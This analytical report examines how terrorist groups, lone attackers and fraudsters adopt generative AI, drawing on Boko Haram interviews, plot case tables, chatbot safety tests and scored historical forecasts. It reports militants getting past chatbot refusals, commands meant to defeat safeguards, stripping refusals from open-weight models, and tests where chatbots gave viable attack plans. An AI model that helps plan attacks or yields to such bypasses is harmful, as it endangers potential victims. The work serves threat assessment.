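Profit is a good explanation for the fraudsters and for the forum members' preference for spam and romance scams over sophisticated hacking, but it doesn't explain who came first. The earliest makers of deepfakes gave their videos away, and people started selling such images in quantity only after the technique was well known. Far more people want pornography than want to commit fraud, so the number of people in each group may matter more here than their motives, as it may with fraudsters and militants.

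An actor's capacity predicts first use poorly, as expected when a tool is cheap and easy to try. Novices were experimenting with chatbots in early 2023, a year before Microsoft and OpenAI named any state hackers. Part of that gap may reflect when companies began to publish, and companies also put more effort into finding spies than petty criminals. Capacity predicts effective use much better. Russian spies and experienced data thieves made the clearest gains, because they already knew what to ask for and could recognise a bad answer.

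None of the earliest misusers was a fringe group that had lost access to banks and platforms, although exclusion should have favoured such groups. Exclusion has still affected which tools some misusers choose. Mainstream companies refuse to make child abuse imagery, which gives offenders a strong reason to use open-weight models. The Russian propagandists were in a country where OpenAI doesn't offer its service, but they got access by using software that hid their location.

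## How quickly have violent groups taken up AI?

Violent groups tried generative AI early. Supporters of Islamic State were making propaganda images with it by about 2023, and former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, say foreign trainers began teaching the group's commanders to use chatbots that year. Researchers disagree about what followed. Several describe slow, piecemeal use that has made little difference, but a Cambridge study published in July 2026, based on interviews with the former Boko Haram members, describes armed factions that routinely use AI to plan, carry out and review attacks.

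The table counts each lag from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Date | Who | Recorded use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Boko Haram commanders, by former members' accounts | Training in operational use | About a year at most |
| August 2023 | A technology outlet that supports Islamic State | Advice on using ChatGPT safely | 9 months |
| March 2024 | An Islamic State supporter | News bulletin with an AI-generated presenter | 16 months |
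| January 2025 | A lone attacker in Las Vegas | Planning an explosion | 26 months |
| June 2025 | The magazine of Islamic State Khorasan | Official guidance for supporters | 31 months |

These lags are short. By comparison, the first known terrorist appeal for bitcoin came seven years after bitcoin's launch. Before ChatGPT was released, a lone attacker, Jaswant Singh Chail, had discussed with an AI companion his plan to kill the Queen. Police arrested him at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. So the disagreement is mostly about whether violent groups use AI routinely and effectively.

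### The case for slow adoption

Sceptics start from the premise that terrorists are cautious about weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. AI therefore has to compete with methods that already work. CSIS expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", making low-level attackers modestly more competent.

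Wells found in 2025 that terrorists were adopting AI more slowly than organised criminals. Lack of money or skill isn't a convincing explanation, because many AI tools are free and easy to use. Ageing leaders and rigid hierarchies don't explain much either, since old, hierarchical criminal organisations have adopted AI. Wells suggests instead that militants in the countries worst affected by terrorism may be doing well enough without it.

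Wells also found that early experiments with AI didn't reliably lead to regular use. Videos with AI-generated newsreaders drew a lot of attention in 2024, but most propagandists kept to their established methods. Even British far-right groups and personalities used AI-generated content in only about 2 percent of their posts on X between January and May 2025.

Islamic State's record is similar. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, by Broekaert and Clarke, describes how supporters tried AI before official outlets did. After the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin about it with an AI-generated presenter. Other supporters argued about whether Muslims could use a tool that unbelievers had built and trained on their own data. Later videos blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on creating lifelike beings.

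In June 2025, Islamic State Khorasan's magazine published official guidance that called using AI a personal religious duty. The publisher soon withdrew that claim as a mistake but left the rest of the article in place. The amateurish advice covered privacy and translation, and suggested asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest fashion business. The magazine did not discuss using AI to plan attacks.

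There is little evidence that any of this propaganda won more recruits. AI makes content easier to produce for everybody, including governments and rival movements, but the audience has no more time to read it. Broekaert and Clarke rightly note that a few extra recruits could still have lethal consequences.

The sceptics accept that AI can speed up research on targets and weapons, but much of that information was already online. Wells found no public case up to September 2025 in which AI had given an attacker something that would have been hard to get elsewhere. Much of the skill in an attack also comes from practice, which a chatbot can't provide by explaining the procedure.

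*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that the terrorist threat was persistent and broadly stable. This tells us only a little about AI, because most of the reports date from 2025 and cover the threat as a whole. The threat would also look stable if AI helped plotters and police about equally.

### What former Boko Haram members described

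Boko Haram has split into two rival factions, Islamic State's regional affiliate ISWAP and a group usually known as JAS. Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism at the University of Cambridge, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions in north-east Nigeria. The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, according to her *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). Although she had been working on Boko Haram for almost a decade, she says in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that persuading people to talk still took a lot of trust-building.

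HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes her findings. Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, repeatedly visited their camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. Between 30 and 50 leaders and chosen fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and stayed in touch afterwards to help. JAS got its training from different jihadist contacts. Knowledge of how to use AI, like knowledge of drones, spread through ties between groups.

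Both factions then set up specialist AI units behind the front line. Unit members asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions with several companies, with help from contacts outside Nigeria. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed questions to a commander or the unit and waited for an answer.

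This arrangement gets round poor internet access, which sceptics reasonably saw as an obstacle. Only about 13 percent of people in Chad, one of the countries around ISWAP's territory, used the internet in 2025. But fighters don't each need a connection, because a unit with one laptop and one connection can answer questions for a whole faction.

Interviewees said the units used AI before attacks to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons, improve explosive devices and plan tactics. They said commanders also asked it for advice during fighting, and the units used it afterwards to work out what had gone wrong. The chatbots they named were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. These sometimes refused to help, but interviewees said trained members could usually deal with refusals.

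If these accounts are accurate, both factions were using AI routinely by 2025 at the latest, but the public picture at the time was very different. In June 2025, GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described African groups' use of AI as early-stage and unsophisticated. In an unpublished 2026 paper, the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer observed that jihadists in particular did not seem to be using generative AI, and attributed this to a lack of operational need.

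### Did AI make Boko Haram more effective?

Former Boko Haram members believed AI had helped the group, and spoke of more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one former fighter, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

Another told Juelich that his group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and had then learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. The story is plausible, but it is weak evidence that AI changed the group's tactics. Losing 60 men is a strong reason to try smaller units, with or without a chatbot's advice. The faction also had foreign instructors who could have given the same advice. Islamic State's drone trainers reached ISWAP during the same period, so its methods were changing for other reasons too.

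AI sometimes failed badly. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, ISWAP used AI to work out how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen men died in training, and eight made the jump. ISWAP trusted AI enough to risk its fighters' lives, which suggests that it had adopted the technology seriously but was not using it effectively.

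The more worrying possibility is that AI helps a group keep abilities it would otherwise lose. Broekaert and Clarke recount that Islamic State's car bombs declined in quality towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. A group that loses its experts might use AI to recover some of their knowledge. This would make the group more dangerous without producing a new kind of weapon for analysts to notice. Practical skill is again the limit, because a chatbot can only partly replace it.

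### How far to trust the interviews

The study's 57 interviews were with 27 people, so they provide at most 27 independent accounts. Former members were recalling events from up to three years earlier, and some had reasons to distort them. Someone who worked with a prestigious new technology may exaggerate its importance, and someone who helped design a bomb may prefer to credit AI with the design. Because the factions restricted access to AI, ordinary fighters knew about much of its use only second-hand.

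The accounts are more believable because former members of rival factions described similar arrangements, even though the factions were trained by different people. They would have had to cooperate to make everything up, and they had little reason to. The motorcycle story is also unlikely to have been invented, since it doesn't flatter anyone.

Juelich did not measure uplift or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible, and she acknowledges her study's limits (Small Wars Journal, 2026). She also didn't test whether the factions' methods would work against the latest safeguards. The training her interviewees described took place between 2023 and 2025, and companies have replaced their models several times since.

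Other writers have sometimes overstated Juelich's findings. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, writes that her research shows how easily terrorist groups can bypass all of the chatbots' guardrails. But ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards".

One movement also cannot represent violent groups in general. Boko Haram's factions have territory, thousands of people they could teach and foreign patrons, while most groups have much less. Juelich studied these factions because she had spent years gaining access to them. They may be unusually advanced in their use of AI, or researchers may not have asked other groups about theirs.

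### Lone attackers

In Europe and North America, the known operational cases mostly involve individuals. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in these regions since the start of 2025. It analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part.

The table gives some of the best-known cases, including one from outside ICCT's regions. It draws on Wells, Broekaert and Clarke, CSIS and ICCT.

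| Case | Attacker or suspect | What AI reportedly contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | A man who died by suicide in an explosion | Help with planning |
| Vienna, April 2025 | An 18-year-old inspired by Islamic State | Conversations about violent fantasies and explosives; investigators found no imminent plot |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | A 16-year-old who stabbed people at a school | Drafting a manifesto and preparing the attack |
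| New York, June 2025 | A man accused of throwing a bomb onto subway tracks | Help with making the device, by his own account |
| Delhi, November 2025 | A cell with links to al-Qaeda | Research on making an explosive device, according to prosecutors |
| Montreal, August 2026 | A teenager suspected of planning a school attack | Possible help with planning, according to police |

The lone attackers used chatbots much as other people do, to look things up, draft documents and talk through ideas. No case in the table shows that the attacker would have failed without AI. Wells doubted whether at least two of the three cases from Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York counted as terrorism.

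A chatbot probably matters more to someone working alone than to a member of an experienced group, who can ask a colleague. Islamic State's virtual plotters used to advise people working alone, and Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots to take over more of that role. An attacker would then no longer need a contact in Islamic State, and investigators would lose a link that used to lead them from one plotter to others.

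But a company can read the conversations people have with a chatbot on its servers, unlike messages in an encrypted app. Broekaert and Clarke cite the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations but, they judge, failed to act on them properly. Some Islamic State supporters are aware of the risk of being reported. On one of the group's chat servers, a user recommended running open-weight models at home so that no company could report the questions to the police.

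The Delhi suspects, by contrast, worked as a group. Indian investigators reportedly alleged in a May 2026 charge sheet that the main accused used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a rocket-type device. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) describes the suspects as an al-Qaeda-aligned module that used ChatGPT for research before the deadly explosion near the Red Fort. Because the main accused reportedly used YouTube as well, it is hard to say what ChatGPT added, and the allegations have yet to be proven in court.

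Evidence about other groups' use of AI is weaker. Broekaert and Clarke report that two analysts suggested JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, may be using open-weight models to help modify its drones. The analysts inferred this from what the drones could do, but expertise from sources other than AI might explain that equally well.

The number of plots involving AI will probably rise even if AI makes nobody more dangerous. Wells pointed out that hundreds of millions of people already used chatbots and that plotters would too. Suppose investigators look at 45 plots a year, and the share of plotters who ask a chatbot about their plans grows from 20 to 60 percent as chatbots replace search engines. The count of AI-assisted plots would triple, from 9 to 27, with no increase in attacks.

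### What tests of chatbots found

Chatbots sometimes help people who ask about terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism, a British organisation that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models and got usable information from 32 percent of them, according to DW. In a later round with more than 130 models, three in five failed its safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its staff.

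The three-in-five figure depends on a strict pass mark. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 overall. Suppose that a model has a 0.5 percent chance of giving such an answer to any one request, and that testers make 200 requests. The chance that it fails is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63,

or 63 percent, although it refuses 199 requests out of 200 on average. A strict standard makes sense for mass-casualty weapons, where one good answer could be too many. But the share of models that fail isn't the chance that a terrorist gets help.

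These tests make it believable that Juelich's interviewees got useful answers, but they don't show how many groups have tried to get them. A group with a plan that looks viable on paper must still carry it out, and CSIS notes that many attacks collapse because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation.

### Why the evidence points both ways

Propaganda is easy to find because its makers want people to see it. A researcher can join a channel, collect the videos and estimate how many involved AI. Groups try to hide their operational use of AI, which usually becomes public only when police seize a phone, a prosecutor files charges or a former member talks. Anyone who relies on online material will therefore see a lot of propaganda and very little planning, whatever the group is actually doing. Broekaert and Clarke likewise attribute the small number of documented plots to the limits of what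 researchers can see.

An AI company can see more, but it has to identify which accounts belong to a violent group. A faction with thousands of fighters might use only a few subscriptions, opened with help from abroad, on a service with hundreds of millions of ordinary users. Restricting access makes the group look smaller to the company than it is.

The sceptics make two separate claims, that groups have been slow to adopt AI and that AI has had little effect. Juelich's study is strong evidence against the first, at least for Boko Haram, but it provides much less evidence on the second because she didn't measure the effect. So it is quite possible that AI has become a normal part of how some groups fight without yet making them much better at it.

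Even a small effect could cause many deaths. CSIS points out that modest improvements matter when a capable group already carries out many attacks, a description that fits Boko Haram. If AI made a group that kills 1,500 people a year 5 percent deadlier, the group would kill 75 more people a year. Few analysts would call that a transformation of terrorism, and the increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in a war's death toll.

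### What would settle the dispute

Captured laptops would be the best check on the interviews. If the AI units worked as former members say, their computers should contain dated conversations about weapons and tactics going back to 2023 or 2024. Finding only trivial conversations, or finding none on several computers that clearly belonged to the units, would be strong evidence against the former members' claims. AI companies could search their own records for the same conversations if investigators gave them the account details.

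Measuring uplift requires comparing trained units with untrained ones. Both presumably existed for a time, because the trainers taught selected commanders over about two years. Suppose that 40 percent of every unit's attacks failed before the training, and that afterwards 25 percent failed in trained units and 35 percent in untrained ones. The failure rate would have fallen by 15 percentage points in trained units and 5 in untrained ones, so the training would account for about 10 points. AI's own share could be smaller, because the trainers also taught other things and commanders probably chose their best people to attend. Researchers would also need reliable records of failed attacks, which armed groups rarely publish.

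Europe has better records, but too few attacks for a small change to stand out. Europol counted 45 plots in 2025. If 20 percent of plots normally succeed, an average year with that many plots would have 9 successes. Raising the success rate to 25 percent would add about two, but chance alone typically moves the total by two or three, so the modest gain that CSIS expects could go unnoticed in European statistics for years.

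More fieldwork would show whether Boko Haram is unusual. Researchers would have to choose the groups before knowing whether they used AI, and also publish the results for those that didn't. Otherwise the record will overrepresent adopters, as the early histories of militant drone use did.

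## Can the historical pattern forecast AI misuse?

Past forecasts about violent groups and new technology were more accurate about the general form of misuse than about who would do it or when. This finding is rough because only a handful of forecasts are clear enough to score, and hardly any gave a probability. It still matters for AI because a developer choosing a release date most needs to know the timing.

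### Two warnings from 2008

*Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland*, a 2008 report by Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues for the federally funded think tank RAND, assessed how much the United States should worry about terrorists attacking it with drones or cruise missiles. According to SpaceNews, the researchers called such attacks a "niche threat". The weapons could evade defences and strike several places at once, but they were expensive, and the country had plenty of poorly guarded targets that an attacker could hit more cheaply. The researchers gave no time frame and warned that the likelihood was hard to predict, because Hezbollah's cruise missile attack on an Israeli ship in 2006 had surprised both Israeli and American intelligence.

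Inside the United States, the assessment has held up well. The best-known drone plots there, including Rezwan Ferdaus's in 2011, ended in arrests. sUAS News' *FBI thwarts multi-drone terror plot targeting Trump’s White House UFC event* (2026) reports that authorities arrested at least five people in June 2026 over an alleged plan to attack buildings near the White House with explosive drones during a martial arts show. RAND had recommended this kind of police work over costly interceptors.

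RAND's assessment depended on the price of drones, which then fell sharply. DJI began selling the Phantom for $629 in 2013, and by 2020 Chávez and Swed could list 40 violent groups that had used drones. RAND's reasoning that attackers prefer cheap weapons was sound, but in many places drones were now cheap enough for attackers to prefer them. Because the researchers had explained their reasoning, readers could tell when to revise the forecast.

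*From Targeted to Targeters* (2021), a thesis for the US National Intelligence University, acknowledged that terrorists' use of drones was still a niche threat but predicted that it would become mainstream within five years. By July 2026, armed groups in Mali and Colombia were routinely attacking with drones, while Europol had listed no drone attacks in the European Union for 2025. The forecast was right for some wars but not for Europe, and "mainstream" is too vague to judge whether it was right overall.

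The other warning of 2008 came from the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Proliferation and Terrorism, which the US Congress had set up. It concluded that, unless the world acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a WMD somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission's *The Clock Is Ticking* repeated the forecast, and the commission (2010) did so again, adding that the weapon was more likely to be biological.

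The forecast failed if WMD is defined as the commission intended. In the Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee*, a commission member spoke of a successful nuclear or biological attack, and no terrorist had carried one out by the deadline. American criminal law defines the term much more broadly. In April 2013, prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, so the forecast came true under that definition.

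The commission's forecast was also hard to prove wrong, because if five years passed without an attack, the commission could credit decisive action. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained that the commission's report, at over 100 pages, didn't explain how it had arrived at "more likely than not". According to the Arms Control Association, commission member Henry Sokolski also criticised the prediction.

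A single miss is only weak evidence against a forecast like this. Suppose the commission meant that an attack within five years had a 60 percent chance, and a sceptic said 5 percent. The chance of no attack in that time was then 40 percent on the commission's view and 95 percent on the sceptic's, so the outcome favours the sceptic by only 2.4 to 1. A longer period without an attack is stronger evidence. At the same rates, the chance of no attack in the 17 years to the end of 2025 would be 4 percent on the commission's view and 84 percent on the sceptic's, a ratio of about 19 to 1.

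### The scenarios of 2018

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and colleagues considered AI that existed in February 2018, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. February 2023 is therefore the natural deadline for judging their predictions. They said their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might never happen. They also made general predictions, including that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and make attacks more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

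The digital scenarios have proved largely accurate. The researchers expected impostors to use synthetic speech, and the first widely reported fraud with a cloned voice came 13 months later. They thought chatbots might "eventually" pose as someone else on video, as deepfaked colleagues did in the Arup fraud of early 2024. They also described AI that finds software flaws and helps to break into networks. In one story, well-defended companies use AI to find their own flaws, and criminals in eastern Europe adopt the same methods a year or two later. AI did begin doing this work on a large scale, but mostly in 2025 and 2026, after the five-year forecast period had ended.

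The physical scenarios have mostly not come true. In one, a cleaning robot slips in among identical robots at a ministry, recognises the finance minister and explodes. In another, AI directs swarms of attack drones. Armies have begun to use simple swarms, but there is no well-documented case of militants doing so. Brundage and colleagues themselves gave a likely reason for the difference. Other people can often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks, but an attacker still has to buy the robots or drones.

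*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in early 2018, was partly wrong to predict that AI would let attackers keep their distance and stay anonymous. Many misusers chose models that ran on a company's computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic used their own records to catch some of them. Nobody was selling general-purpose chatbots on that scale at the time, so the researchers had little reason to expect this.

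### The list of 2019

*Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* contains the most testable forecasts. Gartenstein-Ross and his co-authors sorted five kinds of AI into those that violent groups were likely to adopt within five years and those that they might adopt. They rated adoption as likely if the AI would be cheap, easy to use, commercially available and suited to what the groups were already doing. They stressed that adoption did not mean success.

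| Kind of AI | Forecast | Public record by November 2024 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Likely | AI-generated newsreaders in extremist videos after attacks in March and May 2024 | Right |
| Virtual agents, or chatbots | Likely | Boko Haram commanders learning to use chatbots from 2023, by former members' accounts | Right technology, wrong use |
| Social network mapping | Possible | No well-documented case | Can't be scored |
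| Voice AI and automated social engineering | Possible, although the text calls adoption "unlikely" | No well-documented case among militants; fraudsters cloned a voice in March 2019 | Right for militants |
| Person and object recognition | Possible | No well-documented case | Fits the forecast |

One forecast was that militants would use deepfakes for forgery, such as fake footage of Western soldiers desecrating the Qur'an or of George W. Bush plotting the September 11 attacks with Ariel Sharon. The best-known examples of militant use turned out to be artificial newsreaders. Unlike a forged atrocity, a newsreader does not have to deceive people and only has to read the script. CSIS points out that it also spares a human narrator the risk of identification and capture.

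The 2019 study predicted that chatbots would flood social media with inflammatory posts, and that "recruitbots" would identify recruits and perhaps make the first approach. CSIS cites a report that a group affiliated with al-Qaeda offered a guide to radicalising recruits with chatbots, but there is little sign that this became routine. The study's summary said that groups would probably use AI in planning attacks, but its detailed list doesn't include fighters asking a chatbot for advice, which is the use that former Boko Haram members describe. In 2019 companies mostly used chatbots for customer service and taking orders.

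Social network mapping means working out who matters in a community and how people are connected. Islamic State did this by hand before it captured towns in Syria and Iraq, with help from former Iraqi intelligence officers. A group that now did it with software would have no reason to advertise it, so we can infer very little from the lack of known cases.

If we accept that both of the likely items happened and none of the possible ones did, the two criteria sorted all five correctly. There are ten ways to choose two items from five, so a random guess would have done as well one time in ten. This is weak evidence that the criteria work, and it is weaker still because one item was not scored.

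The study's drone forecasts were less accurate. It listed six developments that violent groups would probably exploit by November 2024. One was drones that carry heavier loads, which fits a CSIS report that the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone in 2023 to drop one of its members into Punjab. Another was drones that spray chemicals, but there is no well-documented attack of that kind. The list omitted the fast first-person-view drones that became important in Ukraine and Mali, although it included better components for home-built models.

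### Actor, form or timing?

| Forecast | Deadline | Actor | Form | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND on attacks in the United States | None | Not specific | Right so far | No date to score |
| WMD commission | End of 2013 | Not specific | Wrong | Wrong |
| Brundage and colleagues | February 2023 | Too broad to score | Mostly right online, not for physical attacks | Mixed |
| The 2019 list | November 2024 | Right that violent groups would adopt | Right technologies, partly wrong uses | Right, within a wide window |

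Forecasts of the form misuse would take were the most accurate, but form was also the easiest part to predict. Some of the 2018 scenarios were already happening on a small scale, and the cloned-voice fraud took place eight months before the 2019 list came out. Form also becomes harder to predict as the forecast gets more specific. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites Europol's count for 2024, which included 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings and 8 stabbings. A year later arson had fallen to 7 and stabbings had risen to 15. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that terrorists in Europe would keep using simple weapons and still been wrong within a year about arson remaining the most common method.

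A War on the Rocks article on militants' drones shows the same difference. It predicted that drone attacks would grow in number but not change in form, and that militants were unlikely to use drones widely against civilians. Attacks did increase, but a third of the people hit in Colombia in early 2026 were civilians.

History would have been a poor guide to who would misuse generative AI first. People with a political or religious cause were the first recorded misusers of four of the five earlier technologies: radio, computer networks, encryption and consumer drones. Anyone who applied that pattern to generative AI in 2017 would have watched militants and fringe movements and missed the hobbyists and fraudsters who came first. The earlier pattern may not be real, because histories of misuse tend to select cases that involve militants.

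Forecasters expected some misuses too late and others too early. Cloned voices arrived almost as soon as people warned of them, while AI took more than seven years to carry out most of a hacking campaign. Forecasts without dates avoid this problem but are much less useful. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2021 United Nations survey in which all 27 experts thought it "very likely" or "somewhat likely" that terrorists would use AI maliciously. The experts were right, but without a date, their forecast could not help anyone plan a product launch.

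### Where AI resembles earlier technologies

AI resembles the consumer drone in ways that should help forecasters. Chatbots are general-purpose products that companies improve for ordinary customers, and violent groups benefit from the same improvements. CSIS expects terrorists to rely on commercial and open models rather than build their own, much as Islamic State relied on DJI drones. Boko Haram members who described the group's AI units named the same chatbots that students and office workers use. Knowledge of AI also spreads through personal contacts, as when foreign trainers taught Boko Haram's commanders.

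Militants generally put both drones and AI to routine uses first. Most filmed with drones before they attacked with them, and most known terrorist use of AI is still propaganda, translation and research. The exceptions include al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and Boko Haram's commanders, who had instructors and reportedly went straight to operational uses. A forecaster can reasonably expect other groups with instructors to skip the routine uses of AI too.

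### Where the resemblance fails

Unlike a drone, which gives its owner an aerial view but no guidance on using it in an ambush, AI supplies expertise as well as a tool. Kempkey and colleagues compare it with two older sources of advice, manuals and human mentors. A manual can't answer questions or help when something goes wrong. A mentor can do both, but may be an informant or under surveillance. A chatbot can adapt its advice without another person learning of the plot.

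AI seems to offer expertise to everybody, which should weaken the link between a group's existing skills and what it can do, but the evidence so far is mixed. Bomb-making manuals were freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, because carrying out an attack was harder than learning how. Posts on criminal forums also suggest that skilled users have gained more from AI than novices have. If that continues, a group's capacity will remain a good predictor of how effectively it uses AI.

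Trying AI costs almost nothing. Suppose a new scam works once in 1,000 attempts and earns $500 when it does. Each attempt earns 50 cents on average, so a scammer will lose money if an attempt costs a dollar but make a good profit if it costs a cent. At that price many more people will experiment, including many who will never succeed.

First use is less useful for forecasting than it used to be. Islamic State showed both its intentions and its resources when it bought hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of drone equipment, whereas a question to a chatbot may show only curiosity. If nearly every kind of actor tries a new model within months, the lag before first use is close to zero for all of them and can't help predict which will become dangerous.

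AI also improves much faster than drones did. A militant who wanted a better drone had to buy one, whereas a company can upgrade its chatbot for every customer overnight. A group that failed with one model might succeed with its replacement months later without having learned anything. On the four-stage curve, the wait for a better product could shrink from years to months. Safeguards can improve just as quickly, however, so past successes and failures may both be poor guides to what a group can do with a newer model.

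Plotters have to get physical goods from somewhere, which gives investigators a chance to catch them. Kempkey and colleagues describe a French extremist who asked a Ukrainian serviceman to sell him weapons for a series of attacks in 2016. The serviceman told the security service, which let the sale go ahead and then arrested the buyer at the border. A plotter can get advice from a chatbot without involving such a supplier. That advantage ends when the plotter needs weapons or materials, so it applies much more to planning than to attacks.

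The biggest difference is between hosted and open-weight models. The company that hosts a model can keep records of conversations, refuse requests and close accounts, which is more control than DJI ever had over drones it had already sold. In a study cited by Kempkey and colleagues, researchers sent 2,250 requests to five AI platforms in the summer of 2023 and got relevant answers to 30 percent of those about planning attacks. Commands meant to defeat the safeguards barely raised the success rate, because ordinary requests of all kinds already worked 49 percent of the time. By late 2024, criminals on forums were complaining that such commands soon stopped working.

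Users of an open-weight model can remove its built-in refusals. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offered 368,944 text-generation models on 26 May 2026, according to CSIS, though many are variants of the same few models. Developers permanently lose control of open-weight models once they release them, so the history of drones is a better guide to these models than to hosted ones.

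### Will battlefield AI reach militants?

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August 2026, applies the historical pattern most directly. It deals with civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not fought between great powers, and asks whether they make catastrophic terrorism more dangerous as AI improves. Kempkey and colleagues use a simple formula:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

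They then judge how skills and equipment from war zones might change each term. They use the British government's scale for expressing uncertainty, in which "likely or probable" means a 55 to 75 percent chance.

| Term | In the near term | As AI advances |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate rises | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Success rate rises | Likely or probable | Highly likely |
| Severity rises | Unlikely | A realistic possibility |

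Confidence in these judgements is moderate. People and weapons clearly move from wars to militant groups, but so far this has spread human skill, not AI. Men linked to Latin American cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. Ukraine's help to the Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad reportedly played only a modest role, and the main rebel group had been making its own drones since 2019.

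The percentages describe only the direction of change, so a 70 percent chance that the success rate rises is compatible with a very small rise. The researchers also assume that militants will get access to sufficiently capable AI, but do not predict when.

Drone swarms are a concrete example of AI that militants could misuse. By 2025 Ukrainian units had software that let one operator choose a target while several drones coordinated the strike. This was the first known routine use of swarming in combat, though one analyst thought it fell short of a true swarm. The software is easy to copy, but using it still takes suitable drones, practice and people who can fix it under fire. The first militants to use swarms will therefore probably have a state sponsor or a visiting specialist. History supports this forecast of how militants will acquire swarms much better than it supports any particular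 date.

Most people who learn to fight abroad also never use the skill at home. Kempkey and colleagues cite research by Thomas Hegghammer, which found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad later joined a plot in the West. But plots that included these fighters were more likely to kill than plots without them, so even a few trained people can matter.

### Three sample forecasts

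A useful forecast starts from a base rate, which is how often something happens out of all the cases in which it could have. The forecaster then adjusts that rate for whatever has changed and states in advance which result would prove the forecast wrong.

The three forecasts below illustrate the method. Their probabilities are partly guesswork and are not a sound basis for decisions. The forecasts cover violent plots in Europe and North America in which police, prosecutors or a court say a plotter used generative AI to prepare. Only plots that first become public between 6 December 2026 and 5 December 2027 count.

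| Subject | Illustrative forecast | Base rate | Adjustment | Probability | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Most of the plots will involve one person acting alone | Five of five well-known cases since 2025 | Down, because famous cases aren't a fair sample | 90% | Half or more involve several plotters |
| Form | At least three-quarters will involve guns, bombs, blades, fire or vehicles, without drones | Guns and several kinds of bomb made up over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade | Up for the wider category, down because drones are cheaper | 85% | More than a quarter involve anything else |
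| Timing | At least six plots will be public by 5 December 2027 | At least 11 in about 21 months, or 6.3 a year | Up to about nine a year, as more people use chatbots | 80% | Five or fewer are public by then |

The probability for timing takes a short calculation. If plots become public independently of one another at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of exactly *k* in a year is

*e*^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

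The chance of at least six plots is one minus the total chance of zero to five. That comes to 60 percent if λ is 6.3 and 88 percent if λ is nine. The forecast is 80 percent rather than 88 because nine is a guess and plots may come in clusters.

Judging whether 80 percent was the right number takes a series of forecasts, not a single result. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always saying 50 percent scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average has done worse than that.

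Anyone making such forecasts should also name the source of the count beforehand, because counts of the same thing can differ widely. Haugstvedt documented 44 drone incidents involving Mexican cartels from 2017 to 2024, while Kempkey and colleagues cite figures totaling 605 cartel drone attacks between 2020 and mid-2023. The two counts presumably use different sources and definitions. A forecaster who took the base rate from one and the result from the other would be badly wrong regardless of what the cartels did.

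None of the three forecasts measures uplift, so all of them could come true even if AI had helped nobody.

### Why common attacks say little about catastrophes

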